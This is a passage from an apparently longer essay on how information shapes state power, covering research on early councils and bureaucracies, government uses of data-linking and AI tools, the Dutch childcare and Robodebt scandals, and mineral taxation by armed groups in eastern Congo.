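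Several other assumptions make eviction a powerful threat. Farmers in the model have no savings and cannot borrow, and those who lose their land become servants in the city. The ruler also keeps his promises, because if he cheated one farmer the others would stop believing him. Farmers who had savings, or who could find land under another ruler, would have less to fear.

The economists apply the model to ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia and extend it to kings who supervise governors. These cases illustrate the theory, but they are a weak test of it because there are only three civilisations and the economists chose them. The model also has no council or assembly. Each farmer deals with the ruler individually, so a weak ruler offers better terms but never has to give anyone a say in how he governs.

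### Councils as a source of information

In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) asked whether poor information also led rulers to share political power. Stasavage (2020) explains the reasoning at length in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*. Like Scott, he starts with rulers who do not know what people produce and so demand too much or too little tax. Members of a council knew the local harvests and could help collect the tax. They had some reason to be truthful if they and the ruler both wanted something the tax would pay for, such as defence. A ruler who depended on their knowledge had to pay attention to what they wanted, even if they had no formal veto.

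The difficulty is greater where the land is varied. If a whole valley has the same soil and rainfall, a ruler can inspect one field and estimate the yield of the others. If conditions change every few kilometres, he would have to inspect every field. Ahmed and Stasavage therefore measured how much potential crop yields, in calories, varied across a block of nine map squares around each society, each square about ten kilometres wide. As in the grain study, these were estimates of what the land could yield without irrigation.

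They compared this measure with records of government in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. Anthropologists chose its 186 societies to be as independent of one another as possible. Most of the descriptions date from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, although the Aztec one is from the sixteenth. The main analysis covered 158 societies, and about 60% of them had a council at the local or central level.

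Societies on more varied land were more likely to have a council. Ahmed and Stasavage report a coefficient of 0.064 in *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix*, with land variation measured on a nearly logarithmic scale. A society with twice as much local variation was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a council, and one with ten times as much was about 15 points more likely. The estimate accounts for region, rainfall and terrain. The effect is modest, and all these factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in which societies had councils.

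Varied land might also have encouraged neighbours to trade or share food and to set up councils to manage that. Ahmed and Stasavage found no link between local variation and the importance of trade, and the link between variation and councils remained when they accounted for food sharing. They also tested the link using the Columbian Exchange, as the grain study did. New crops increased the variation in potential yields more in some places than in others, and councils were more common where it had increased most. But the sample describes each society at only one date, so this test cannot show that any council appeared after the new crops.

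The result is less certain when the comparison controls for each society's main crop. The coefficient falls only to 0.052, but it is no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample shrinks by thirty societies, which makes any estimate less precise.

The effect also varies by region. It is strong in Mesoamerica and the Andes and in the eastern Americas, but there is no sign of it in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage reply that uncertainty should matter only where people could plausibly revolt or leave. Yet Stasavage's book cites scholars who think sparse population made it easy to leave a ruler in precolonial Africa, so the effect should have been visible there. The regional estimates are too imprecise to refute the theory, but they do not support it.

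The comparison uses indirect measures of both consent and rulers' knowledge. The sample records whether a council existed, so a few elders who advised a chief can count the same as an assembly that could stop him. Local variation in crops is a proxy for rulers' ignorance, because nobody recorded how much these rulers knew about the harvest.

### Officials who replaced councils

A ruler could also hire officials to gather information. Stasavage argues that bureaucracy was the main alternative to ruling with a council. Officials could inspect fields, then set and collect the tax. They owed the ruler their jobs, whereas council members had a position in society that did not depend on him.

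About a third of the societies in the cross-cultural sample had bureaucrats, which the coders defined as subordinates the ruler chose from outside his family. In societies without bureaucrats, councils were associated with more varied land, as the theory predicts. In societies with bureaucrats, the land was about equally varied whether or not there was a council. One would expect this if officials had solved the ruler's information problem. However, nearly all the societies with bureaucrats were also larger, with a government above the local community, and something else about large societies might explain the difference.

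Stasavage's main historical example is China, where the first clear evidence of bureaucratic rule comes from the Western Zhou dynasty (1047 to 772 BCE). Chinese officials learned early how soil affected harvests, which helped them judge how much each area could pay. Later dynasties recruited officials through examinations, so emperors did not have to rely on powerful families for staff.

Before Islam, Arabian rulers generally governed through councils, and Muhammad himself seems to have consulted widely. The Arab armies that conquered Iraq then took over a tax administration that the Sasanian empire had built within the previous century or so. The caliphs could now raise revenue without much consultation, and their office became hereditary. Stasavage thinks that if the conquest had come a hundred years earlier, the Arabs would have found no bureaucracy to inherit, and Middle Eastern politics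 might have developed very differently.

European kings had very little administration of this kind. Philip IV of France, who reigned from 1285 to 1314 and had a reputation for centralising power, employed only a few dozen permanent officials in his central government. He raised money by negotiating with one local group after another.

Stasavage compares the results using central tax revenue as a share of economic output. Song China in 1086 and Abbasid Iraq in 850 collected more than ten times the share that England and France did around 1300. A historian quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011) puts Song revenue at about 13% of national income in 1080. If that is right, the English and French kings collected roughly 1%. The comparison leaves out local taxes and European church tithes, but Stasavage argues that including them would not change his conclusion.

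He also uses trade to separate the effect of bureaucracy from that of economic growth. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, he points out that commerce expanded rapidly in both China and medieval Europe. This growth strengthened European towns because kings needed their cooperation. But the Song state used its existing central tax authorities to tax trade in the cities.

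These comparisons make the second premise more plausible, but they involve only a few regions, which differed in many ways besides their tax offices. Estimates of medieval output are also rough. And a ruler who was already strong might have been able both to build a bureaucracy and to ignore any council, in which case the bureaucracy would be a result of his power as well as a cause of it.

### Taxes, mines and slaves

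A well-known theory holds that taxation produces representation, because a ruler who needs taxpayers' money has to give them some influence in return. A ruler who owns a silver mine, by contrast, can pay his soldiers without asking anybody. If this is right, a government that became better at taxing its people might depend on them more rather than less.

Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, tested the theory on 40 cases from 31 past polities, mostly in Europe, Asia and North America. Four places appear at more than one date, including Rome at seven. Stasavage is an author of both this study and the work on councils, so the two do not come from competing researchers.

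To compare societies that had written constitutions with others that left only ruins, the researchers built an "autocracy index" from simple questions that either texts or archaeology could answer. Four groups of questions cover how concentrated power was, such as whether there was a palace more than five times the size of an average house, whether monuments celebrated individual rulers, and whether leaders inherited their position. Two more groups cover how far ordinary people could take part, with questions about open plazas and access to writing. Each group has an average score between zero and one, and the six averages add up to a total between zero and six.

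The team separately recorded how each government financed itself. External financing comes from resources, trade routes or slaves that rulers control directly, while internal financing comes from broad taxes or labour owed by the population. The team also counted royal estates as external and marketplace fees as internal. They then compared the index with one factor at a time.

| Factor compared with the autocracy index | Share of variation it accounts for | Cases |
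|---|---|---|
| External financing | 54% | 40 |
| External minus internal financing | 44% | 39 |
| How rulers chose and controlled officials | 53% | 31 |
| Number of levels in the hierarchy | 17% | 35 |
| Size of population | 11% | 40 |
| Time since farming began in the region | 5% | 39 |

Governments with more external revenue were clearly more autocratic. Population mattered much less, and some large societies shared power for a long time. The Zapotec city of Monte Albán had relatively collective government for more than a thousand years.

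Feinman and colleagues call their results for internal financing alone "less robust", because every government in the sample raised at least some revenue from its own people. The study therefore links mines, slaves or trade routes to autocracy more clearly than it links taxes to shared rule.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A silver mine may let a ruler do without his subjects' support, but an autocrat can also more easily seize a mine or enslave people. In these tests, the researchers compared two variables at a time without adjusting for others, so a third factor could have produced both. The seven observations of Rome are also not independent of one another.

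Some of the coding required judgement. Specialists helped write the questions, revised them during the project, and scored the societies they knew best. Two authors checked the scores for consistency, and the whole group reviewed them at a workshop, but the coders knew what the theory predicted. Internal and external revenue can also be hard to distinguish. A labour tax counts as internal and coerced labour as external, but a farmer's work on a road under official orders could fit either category.

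### When taxpayers have something to withhold

The findings on officials also seem to conflict. Ahmed and Stasavage found that bureaucrats could replace councils, whereas Feinman and colleagues found that merit-based bureaucracies were associated with shared rule. Much of this conflict comes from the definitions. Ahmed and Stasavage's earlier study defines a bureaucrat as someone the ruler has chosen, while Feinman and colleagues consider a bureaucracy less merit-based if the ruler selects its officials or they serve at his whim. Both findings could therefore hold, since a ruler's hand-picked tax inspectors might replace a council and officials bound by rules might work alongside one.

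The disagreement about taxes is harder to resolve, as Song China shows. Its emperors taxed their own population heavily, so the theory of taxation and representation predicts that they shared power. But Stasavage presents them as a leading example of rulers who did not have to share it.

Taxation may force rulers to bargain only while they need people's cooperation to collect it. Philip IV of France needed local groups to agree to a payment and help him raise it, so they could ask for something in return. The Song emperors had officials who could assess and collect taxes themselves. A Chinese merchant might have paid far more than a French one and still had less influence, because the state did not need his help.

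If so, better information can make tax revenue more like income from a mine. The money still comes from the population, but the ruler can count on it whether or not they agree. This would reconcile the two findings, and it is the version of the second premise that matters most for a machine-readable society. It remains a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to know both where each government's revenue came from and how well its officials could assess what people had. Feinman and colleagues did not measure officials' ability to assess this, and Ahmed and Stasavage did not measure revenue sources.

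### Soldiers, parliaments and the order of events

Many rulers have needed their people to fight as well as to provide information. In the cross-cultural sample, Stasavage found that societies that gave warriors great prestige were about twice as likely to have councils as those that gave them none. He thinks both were part of a bargain in which men fought in return for a say, and that the prestige did not itself cause the councils. A perfect record of every harvest would not have given a ruler soldiers, though it might have helped him pay for them. People who could easily leave had bargaining power for a similar reason.

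A different objection, from English history, is that shared government does not always start with a weak ruler. According to a research summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, a US organisation of academics, England became a constitutional state because its government could demand large contributions from its most privileged subjects, and this power to tax the rich helped representation to develop. This is compatible with Stasavage's low figure for English revenue around 1300, since a king could be poor by Chinese standards and still be strong enough to make his nobles pay.

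Representative governments later became very good at collecting taxes. The historian quoted by Marginal Revolution estimates that in the second half of the eighteenth century, China's imperial taxes took about 5% of national product, while Britain's took between 16% and 24% of commodity production. Britain's figure would be lower as a share of national product, which includes services, but the gap was still large. According to *Great Revenue Divergence*, central governments in Western Europe and its offshoots, such as the United States, collected an average of 43% of national output between 2010 and 2019, compared with 27% in non-European countries. Many of the governments that collect the most today hold competitive elections.

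Stasavage explains this by whether the bureaucracy or the assembly came first. A ruler who already has a bureaucracy has little reason to create an assembly. But people who already meet in an assembly are used to acting together and may be able to control a bureaucracy that develops later. European states built strong tax administrations only after their assemblies were well established. The second premise may therefore be right about why rulers begin to share power, but wrong if it implies that they can stop sharing it as soon as they are better informed.

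There is some statistical evidence that shared rule can outlast the conditions that produced it. Ahmed and Stasavage compared 73 modern countries with the historical societies that had lived on their territory. Where those societies had councils, the modern government scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of limits on executive power in 2016. The match between countries and societies is rough, because some countries contain several of these societies and many of the societies have since disappeared or lost influence. Ahmed and Stasavage do not claim, for example, that Canada is a democracy because the Huron governed themselves through councils.

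## What AI can read that a census could not

European kings consulted councils partly because nobody else could tell them what people had. Modern governments had better sources long before AI, chiefly the census. The third premise is that AI can read far more than these sources record.

Software makes a population legible by matching each person's records, extracting facts from text, images and sensor data, inferring what nobody recorded, and using the results in decisions. Clerks did all of this before computers, so the premise depends on how much cheaper or better each step has become.

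### Matching the records of one person

Even with fixed surnames, officials have trouble finding the same person in two sets of records, because people move, change their names or give false ones, and typists make mistakes. Government offices often relied on strict rules, such as matching two records only if certain details agreed exactly, and left doubtful cases to staff.

Statistical software can estimate how likely it is that two records belong to the same person. Splink, a free program from Britain's Ministry of Justice, does this with a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Suppose the odds that a random court record and a random prison record belong to the same person are one to a million. Suppose a shared surname is 1,000 times as common between two records of one person as between records of two different people, and a shared date of birth is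 20,000 times as common. If both match, the odds become 1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 20 to 1. Users choose the threshold above which the software accepts a match.

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, analysts used to wait up to a year for linked data. The ministry's Splink program now links prison, probation and court databases every week, which hold about 66 million records before duplicates are removed. In a pilot in Essex, the ministry also used Splink to find the police reference numbers of people on probation, then sent those numbers to the police each day to learn of any arrests. According to the ministry's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage*, Splink can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute. Britain's Office for National Statistics has matched the 2021 census to an index of people built from administrative records, so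 the census can now be linked to other datasets too.

Records about the same person can be linked without a language model. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested what such models add. On clean voter records from North Carolina they added nothing, because Splink, a standard record-linkage program, already found nearly everyone. But Splink compares spellings, and a name in Russian or Arabic script shares no letters with its English form. Splink found few of these matches, while a method built on language models found many. Language models therefore help most with messy records and with people whose names are written in more than one script.

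Language models can also work out who wrote anonymous text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed the identifying details and asked an AI agent to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and when it gave a name, it was right about nine times in ten. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These accounts were easier to identify than most because their owners had not been hiding. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues but would have needed hours for each person, and that expense used to protect anyone who was not considered worth it.

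### Extracting facts from letters, maps and images

Census answers are easy to tabulate because the questions are standardized. Governments also hold huge quantities of letters, maps and photographs, which until recently only a person could read.

AI can read the replies to public consultations, for example. The British government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that analysing them by hand costs up to £100,000 per consultation and takes months. The government's AI tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, according to the announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

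According to the announcement, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to agree. On a standard measure of agreement that runs from zero to one, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other. Consult still did better, but by a much smaller margin. Consult had a waiting list in July 2026, and the government planned a full rollout for 2027.

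Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scans about 25,000 letters a day, some of them handwritten. Its software flags letters that suggest the writer may be at risk, for example of suicide or domestic violence, so that staff can review them. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes this as a new service that did not replace an earlier one and has no influence on benefit decisions. The software runs on BART, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, so a government does not need the latest AI to do this.

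Maps took longer to automate. Councils hold decades of site boundaries and conservation areas on paper maps, scans and microfiche, according to MHCLG Digital (2025), the digital team of England's housing ministry. Its tool, Extract, turns them into data. In trials at three councils, Extract took three minutes per planning record, compared with one or two hours by hand, according to The Construction Index. The ministry opened it to every council in England in June 2026.

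Other kinds of neural network recognise faces and read number plates. In *Artificial intelligence and the state* (2025), Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues mention a commercial system with more than 30 billion images of faces, which American police use to identify people in photographs within seconds. They also describe a Danish system that reads number plates and fines the owners of vehicles that break local emission rules.

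### Inferring what nobody recorded

Officials have long guessed at what they could not see. Under the French tax on doors and windows, for example, they counted these to estimate the size of a house. Software can combine many weak clues into one estimate.

American researchers often estimate a person's race from census tables of surnames and the racial make-up of where they live. Most countries have no such tables. Dasanaike used language models to estimate race from a person's full name and county. The most accurate model in the main test correctly identified the race of 83.8% of a sample of Florida voters, compared with 78.0% for the older method when it also used first and middle names. The sample contained equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so accuracy in the real electorate would differ.

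That improvement is modest, but the same approach also works where the older method cannot, which is a bigger change. Given names and localities from Lebanon's voter file, the model chose the right religious sect, out of seven, for 66.5% of people, compared with about 14% for random guessing. It recognised 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. In India it identified the official caste category of 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar, and of 57.7% of village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names often don't indicate caste. A better model would not solve this, because names contain limited information about sect or caste.

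Estimated totals can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. Dasanaike's estimates of the size of India's religious groups differed from the census by 0.3 percentage points on average. A government could therefore estimate these totals without asking people their religion, but it would misidentify many people if it used the guesses to single out members of a sect.

Governments were drawing inferences like these before language models. *Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon, 2020) describes a pilot programme in which city health inspectors chose which restaurants to visit by analysing residents' Google searches for symptoms of food poisoning. It also cites an Italian tool that compared people's recorded spending with their declared income. The tool might catch a shopkeeper who hides cash sales, but not a billionaire with offshore trusts, who can spend lavishly without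 exceeding his declared income.

### Acting on the result

In a paper bureaucracy, an official had to read a file before deciding a case. Software can now rank the cases or propose the decision. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) reports an £8.2 million contract with Google to pilot a tool that suggests decisions on routine applications, such as loft extensions. Three English councils will test it, and ministers hope to cut the time per application from eight weeks to four. According to Törnberg and colleagues, Spain's public employment service uses an AI system to calculate unemployment benefits and allocate interviews and training.

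It is easier to accept that AI can read what a census could not than that governments use it that way. Splink is a statistical model, the benefits department relies on a small model from 2019, and the planning tool is an early pilot. The most impressive results for language models come from researchers rather than from government use.

A census tries to count everyone, and better software does not remove that advantage. Linked records describe a benefit claimant in great detail but contain little about someone who deals in cash and avoids government offices.

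### Patterns, associations and sensors

Törnberg and colleagues argue that AI could change how governments understand people, as well as how much they know about them. They compare deliberately simplified versions of statistics and AI, or "ideal types", and offer three hypotheses.

The article predicts a move from variables to patterns. A statistician chooses categories such as age or occupation before collecting data, whereas a neural network forms its own groupings from examples. Citizens can dispute how a census defines race more easily than they can dispute a cluster of traits that has no name. The article quotes the geographer Louise Amoore, who warns that a state could refuse the claims of a group "even where this group simply never existed".

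Neural networks are expected to replace explicit rules with learned associations. Conventional software might pay a benefit if a person's income is below a limit, and a claimant can look up the limit. A neural network trained on past cases contains no such rule. Amazon trained a hiring program on earlier applications and withheld the applicants' gender, but the program inferred it from subtle clues and rejected women.

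Finally, they expect governments to rely less on surveys and more on sensors. People answer surveys only occasionally and know when they are doing so, while phones, cameras and payment systems produce data all the time, often without anyone noticing.

The British examples partly contradict the first hypothesis. The benefits department sorts its post into nine themes that people chose in advance, and Extract looks for boundaries and zones that planners already use. In both cases a neural network fills in existing categories, so AI has made variables cheaper to collect. Törnberg and colleagues accept that the two approaches can coexist and that institutions change slowly. They cite research on Norway's tax administration, where existing laws, organisational structures and data systems made AI difficult to introduce.

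### Whether society still has to be simplified

Fourcade and Gordon argue that it is "no longer necessary to flatten society to make it legible", because software can find categories in whatever data people produce. They call a government that works this way a "dataist state", one that treats society as a set of data flows and sees its job as collecting and processing them.

The planners of Brasília put housing, commerce and leisure in separate zones, which made the city easier to monitor but forced people to live as the plan required. Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, later proposed a district in Toronto where the streets would instead adapt to people, using sensors to detect how each street was being used and giving more room to bicycles or pedestrians as needed. The company abandoned the project, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

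If Fourcade and Gordon are right, Scott's warning that official schemes fail when they leave out local knowledge loses some of its force. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, agree that machine learning discards less information than traditional bureaucracy. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that language models can go further by processing detailed verbal descriptions at a scale once possible only with numbers.

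In Scott's example of the ambulance dispatcher, a language model given the caller's location could probably work out which Durham Road she meant, so the state would not need to call it Route 77.

Decisions still require simplification, however. A benefits office must either pay a claim or refuse it, even if software has taken account of every sentence in the claimant's letter. Governments also continue to standardise people directly. Britain's justice ministry has been piloting a unique identifier for each person in its criminal records, which serves much the same purpose as a compulsory surname. And some local knowledge is never recorded, so no model can extract it from paperwork. A farmer may never have told anyone, for example, which corner of a field floods.

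*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that AI repeats the abstraction Scott criticised, and that the result may be legible to software "but not to the person who actually is in charge". An official who cannot follow how a system reached its answer will struggle to notice which local detail it missed.

Ordinary people may also find it harder to correct mistakes. Farrell and Fourcade point out that people can contest a category only if they know it exists. When American lenders refused to serve poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods, anyone could see the pattern on a map. A newer lending model might use the average battery level of an applicant's phone, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to guess. Officials could therefore have more local detail but receive fewer complaints when it is wrong. Fourcade and Gordon's claim about collecting information is persuasive,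 but the danger Scott described remains.

### Why an accurate test can accuse mostly innocent people

Even a very accurate system can produce more false accusations than correct ones if it searches a whole population for something rare. Suppose 10 million people claim a benefit and one in 1,000 is cheating. A test catches 99% of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 9,900 of the 10,000 cheats and wrongly flag 99,900 of the 9,990,000 honest claimants, so only about one accusation in eleven would be correct.

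| Share of claimants who cheat | Share of honest claimants wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 495,000 | 95,000 | 84% |

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. In the original example, a second test of equal accuracy would leave 9,801 cheats and 999 honest people flagged, so about 91% of the flags would be correct. But if both tests use the same outdated record, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add very little.

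A recent American case shows how records cause such errors. The Department of Homeland Security's SAVE system checks immigration status and citizenship. After the department added Social Security data, states could use SAVE to check their voter rolls in bulk. ProPublica reports that Texas identified 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among 18 million registered voters. Even if all of them had been citizens, the search would have wrongly flagged fewer than one voter in 6,600.

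That would be an extremely low error rate across the electorate, but many of the flags were wrong. In Denton County, SAVE flagged 84 voters and at least 12 of them then proved they were citizens, an error rate of at least 14% among those flagged, according to The Texas Tribune. Texas's secretary of state later complained that some driver's licence records did not show people's current citizenship (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that SAVE's measured accuracy was 98% in 2025, but that figure comes from employees' manual checks and is a poor guide to bulk searches.

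### The Dutch childcare benefits affair and Robodebt

Two earlier scandals involved far more people. The Dutch one was only partly a failure of AI and the Australian one was not, though commentators often describe both that way.

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and later counts were higher. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model that gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International found that these officials received no explanation for the high scores.

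The model helped select people for investigation but did not set the penalty. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of the fees, could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Officials also treated all the clients of certain childcare agencies as suspects. The affair began years before the model existed, and much of the harm would have happened without it. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

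Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, checked benefit claimants' income without machine learning. It compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that claimants had reported every fortnight. Where the two did not match, software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

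Suppose a woman was unemployed for the first half of the year, correctly reported no income and received benefits. She then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the remaining 13 fortnights. The software would spread this across the year and calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had reported no income. She would owe a debt unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

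Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually checked individual cases. Automation let the department go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Australia's Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the outstanding debts and pay A$112 million in compensation.

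The data in this scheme were mostly correct. The employer had reported the right annual income and the claimant had reported the right fortnightly income. Officials drew the wrong inference from these figures, so more accurate matching or extraction would not have prevented the error.

### Whether a wrong reading still gives power

In the farming model of Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, a ruler with poor information does not threaten eviction, because every mistaken eviction reduces his output. Under Robodebt, mistakes did the authority very little harm, because the people accused had to find the evidence and many paid without contesting the debt. A government in that position has little reason to wait for better information before it acts.

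Inaccurate tests can also influence behaviour. In the example of the 10 million claimants, a cheat has a 99% chance of being flagged and an honest person has a 1% chance, so cheating is a very bad idea even though ten out of eleven accusations are false. The difference between these two risks is what deters people, and a government that does not care about false accusations can control a population with a test that would be unacceptable in court. Robodebt let the government take money but gave it little power to make people more honest, because a casual worker who reported every payment correctly could still receive a demand.

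Officials may even benefit from a system that nobody understands. Fourcade and Gordon describe how a new budgeting tool in Idaho cut the Medicaid benefits of a group of disabled people. It took four years and a class action with 4,000 plaintiffs to trace the cuts to a series of gross errors in a spreadsheet. Until then, the belief that an algorithm had made the decision protected officials from political blame.

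Mistakes eventually became expensive in the Netherlands and Australia, but only because parliaments, journalists and courts made them so. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than three years before the government conceded in court that averaging income alone could not establish a debt. If no court had been able to rule against it, the government could have kept the A$751 million it had collected.

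## When knowing about wealth lets a government take it

Robodebt collected money from people who did not owe it. The fourth premise is about a more ordinary case, where a government learns what people own and then takes a share. Data could itself be wealth for that government, or it could help the government find other wealth, such as wages, houses and bank deposits.

### Data as something to take

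Kemp's lootable resources are easy to see, steal and store, but data is not always easy to see. Nobody can assess a database by looking at the building that holds it. The company that runs the servers can read the records, but a government usually has to demand them, buy them or break in.

Data is easy to take, and copying a customer list leaves the original in place, whereas a farmer whose barley is stolen goes without it. Economists call goods like data non-rival because one person's use doesn't use them up, and *Socializing Data* (Coyle, 2022) treats this as one reason why data makes a poor form of private property. People may resist copying less than they would resist a grain tax, since they still have what was copied. But copying a list doesn't give a ruler exclusive control of it. A rival with another copy knows just as much, while the grain in a king's store could feed only one army.

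A government can also store data for a long time, although the data goes out of date. A collector using a ten-year-old list of addresses will go to many of the wrong houses.

Grain and data differ most in their value to whoever takes them. Grain fed soldiers and officials directly, and the number of people a sack could feed didn't depend on what was in the other sacks. Coyle describes data as relational, meaning that its usefulness depends on other data. For example, a camera's image of a face helps the police only if they have a database of faces to compare it with. One person's records can also reveal things about others, so a household cannot fully protect itself by hiding its own records.

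For these reasons data is hard to price. Coyle notes that there are few markets for it, and that the existing ones, such as the trade in credit records, have no standard posted prices. A ruler who took a tenth of everyone's messages could not pay wages with them, as an early ruler could with a tenth of every barley harvest. Google and Facebook use data to earn enormous sums, but mostly by selling advertisements, so their income depends on customers who get their money from somewhere else.

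The fourth premise requires only that data help a government find things it can spend, much as a land register did, so it can hold even though data is a poor match for grain as a form of wealth. Researchers have tested this version of the premise directly.

A government could learn more about the economy every year even as the share of wealth that is easy to seize shrinks. Coyle points out that official statisticians are struggling to classify an economy that increasingly consists of digital services. Her example is John Deere, which argued in American copyright proceedings that a modern tractor is largely software that the farmer licenses from the company. An assessor can count tractors in a yard, but software has no fixed location, and a company can hold the rights to it in whichever country taxes them least.

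### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

On The Great Simplification, host Nate Hagens suggested to Kemp that gold and silver might produce steeper hierarchies than grain, because they pack more value into less space and need no wagons. Kemp agreed "in a sense", since rare metals carry more status. But in *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) found that gold's small size also makes it hard to tax where people mine it in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo.

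The central government had lost control of much of this region by the late 1990s. Militias, foreign-backed groups and soldiers acting on their own all taxed civilians there. The two main minerals are coltan, which manufacturers use in electronics, and gold. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds one to ten grams, which he can hide or swallow.

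Sánchez de la Sierra and a team of surveyors reconstructed the year-by-year history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village, where they trained local people to compile its history and checked the result against private interviews with six to eight households. He then compared what happened in coltan and gold areas when prices changed. In 2000, after Sony announced that its PlayStation 2 would need coltan, the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed by the end of the year. Gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset, and by 2012 it had reached up to six times its earlier price. He used American prices because armed groups in Congo could hardly influence them.

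The table shows how much the yearly chance of each event changed when a mineral's price rose by a factor of about 2.7, or one unit on the logarithmic scale in his model.

| What armed groups did | When coltan rose | When gold rose |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the area | +20 points | No clear effect |
| Taxed minerals leaving the mine | +6 points | No clear effect |
| Charged miners a fee to enter | No clear effect | +4 points (weak evidence) |
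| Held a monopoly of violence at the mine | +7 points | No clear effect |
| Held a monopoly of violence in the village | No clear effect | +12 points |
| Taxed the village food market | −3 points | +7 points |
| Ran a tax administration in the village | −5 points | +7 points |

At coltan mines, armed groups put a roadblock on the path from the mine, inspected the bags and took a share. They did not need to know who lived in the area. Roadblocks were useless for taxing gold, which is easy to hide, so groups at gold mines sold permits to work in the mine and settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. There they taxed market sellers and set up offices to collect the taxes.

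The takeover of coltan areas was violent, although Mayshar and colleagues wrote in their short account of this research that fighting stopped there. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold areas. Armed groups also ruled in gold areas, but they controlled the villages rather than the mines.

The comparison helps show whether visibility matters apart from durability, which the studies of crops could not settle. Both minerals keep indefinitely, and neither is food. They differ mainly in how easily a miner can conceal a day's output, and that difference was enough to change where armed groups settled and what they taxed. This is probably the best evidence that visibility has an effect of its own.

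The comparison between coltan and gold is imperfect. Coltan's bulk also made it difficult to transport, and its effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders flew it out. The two prices rose at different times, when different groups were active. Militias and foreign-backed groups responded to coltan, while men in the Congolese army, who arrived later, accounted for part of the response to gold. Sánchez de la Sierra partly addressed this by comparing each organisation with itself, and the contrast in village administration became stronger. The histories also rely on memory, sometimes of events more than fifteen years earlier.

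The result is awkward for the fourth premise. Visible wealth let armed groups rule without learning much about the population, and when coltan became more valuable they dismantled some of the tax offices and courts they already had. Hidden wealth made them keep track of people. One armed group, the NDC-R, did this extensively. By September 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It held a census in each village, issued tokens as proof of payment, audited taxpayers and charged businesses 10% of their turnover. An organisation like this would have an obvious use for cheap software that links records, but the men at a coltan roadblock would have little use for it.

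The effects of the power to tax depended on who held it. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare from cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia, and 0.32 higher under an army unit, than when nobody controlled the village. Control by outside groups brought no such improvement. Villagers considered village militias legitimate in 75% of the cases he asked about, and outside groups in 17%.

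For a group to prefer taxes to theft, its control also has to last. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a follow-up on the same region by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, studied a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing villages. The rebels began to plunder the people they had taxed. Negotiating with rebels avoided this, but it damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

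### Why information and enforcement multiply

Unlike a rebel group, an established tax office has the law behind it, but it cannot check everyone. The expected cost of hiding income is the tax plus the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the office finds out and the chance that it then manages to collect. For someone who owes 100 and faces a penalty of another 100, the expected cost is 200 multiplied by those two chances.

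| Chance the office finds out | Chance it collects once it knows | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18 |
| 90% | 10% | 18 |
| 90% | 90% | 162 |

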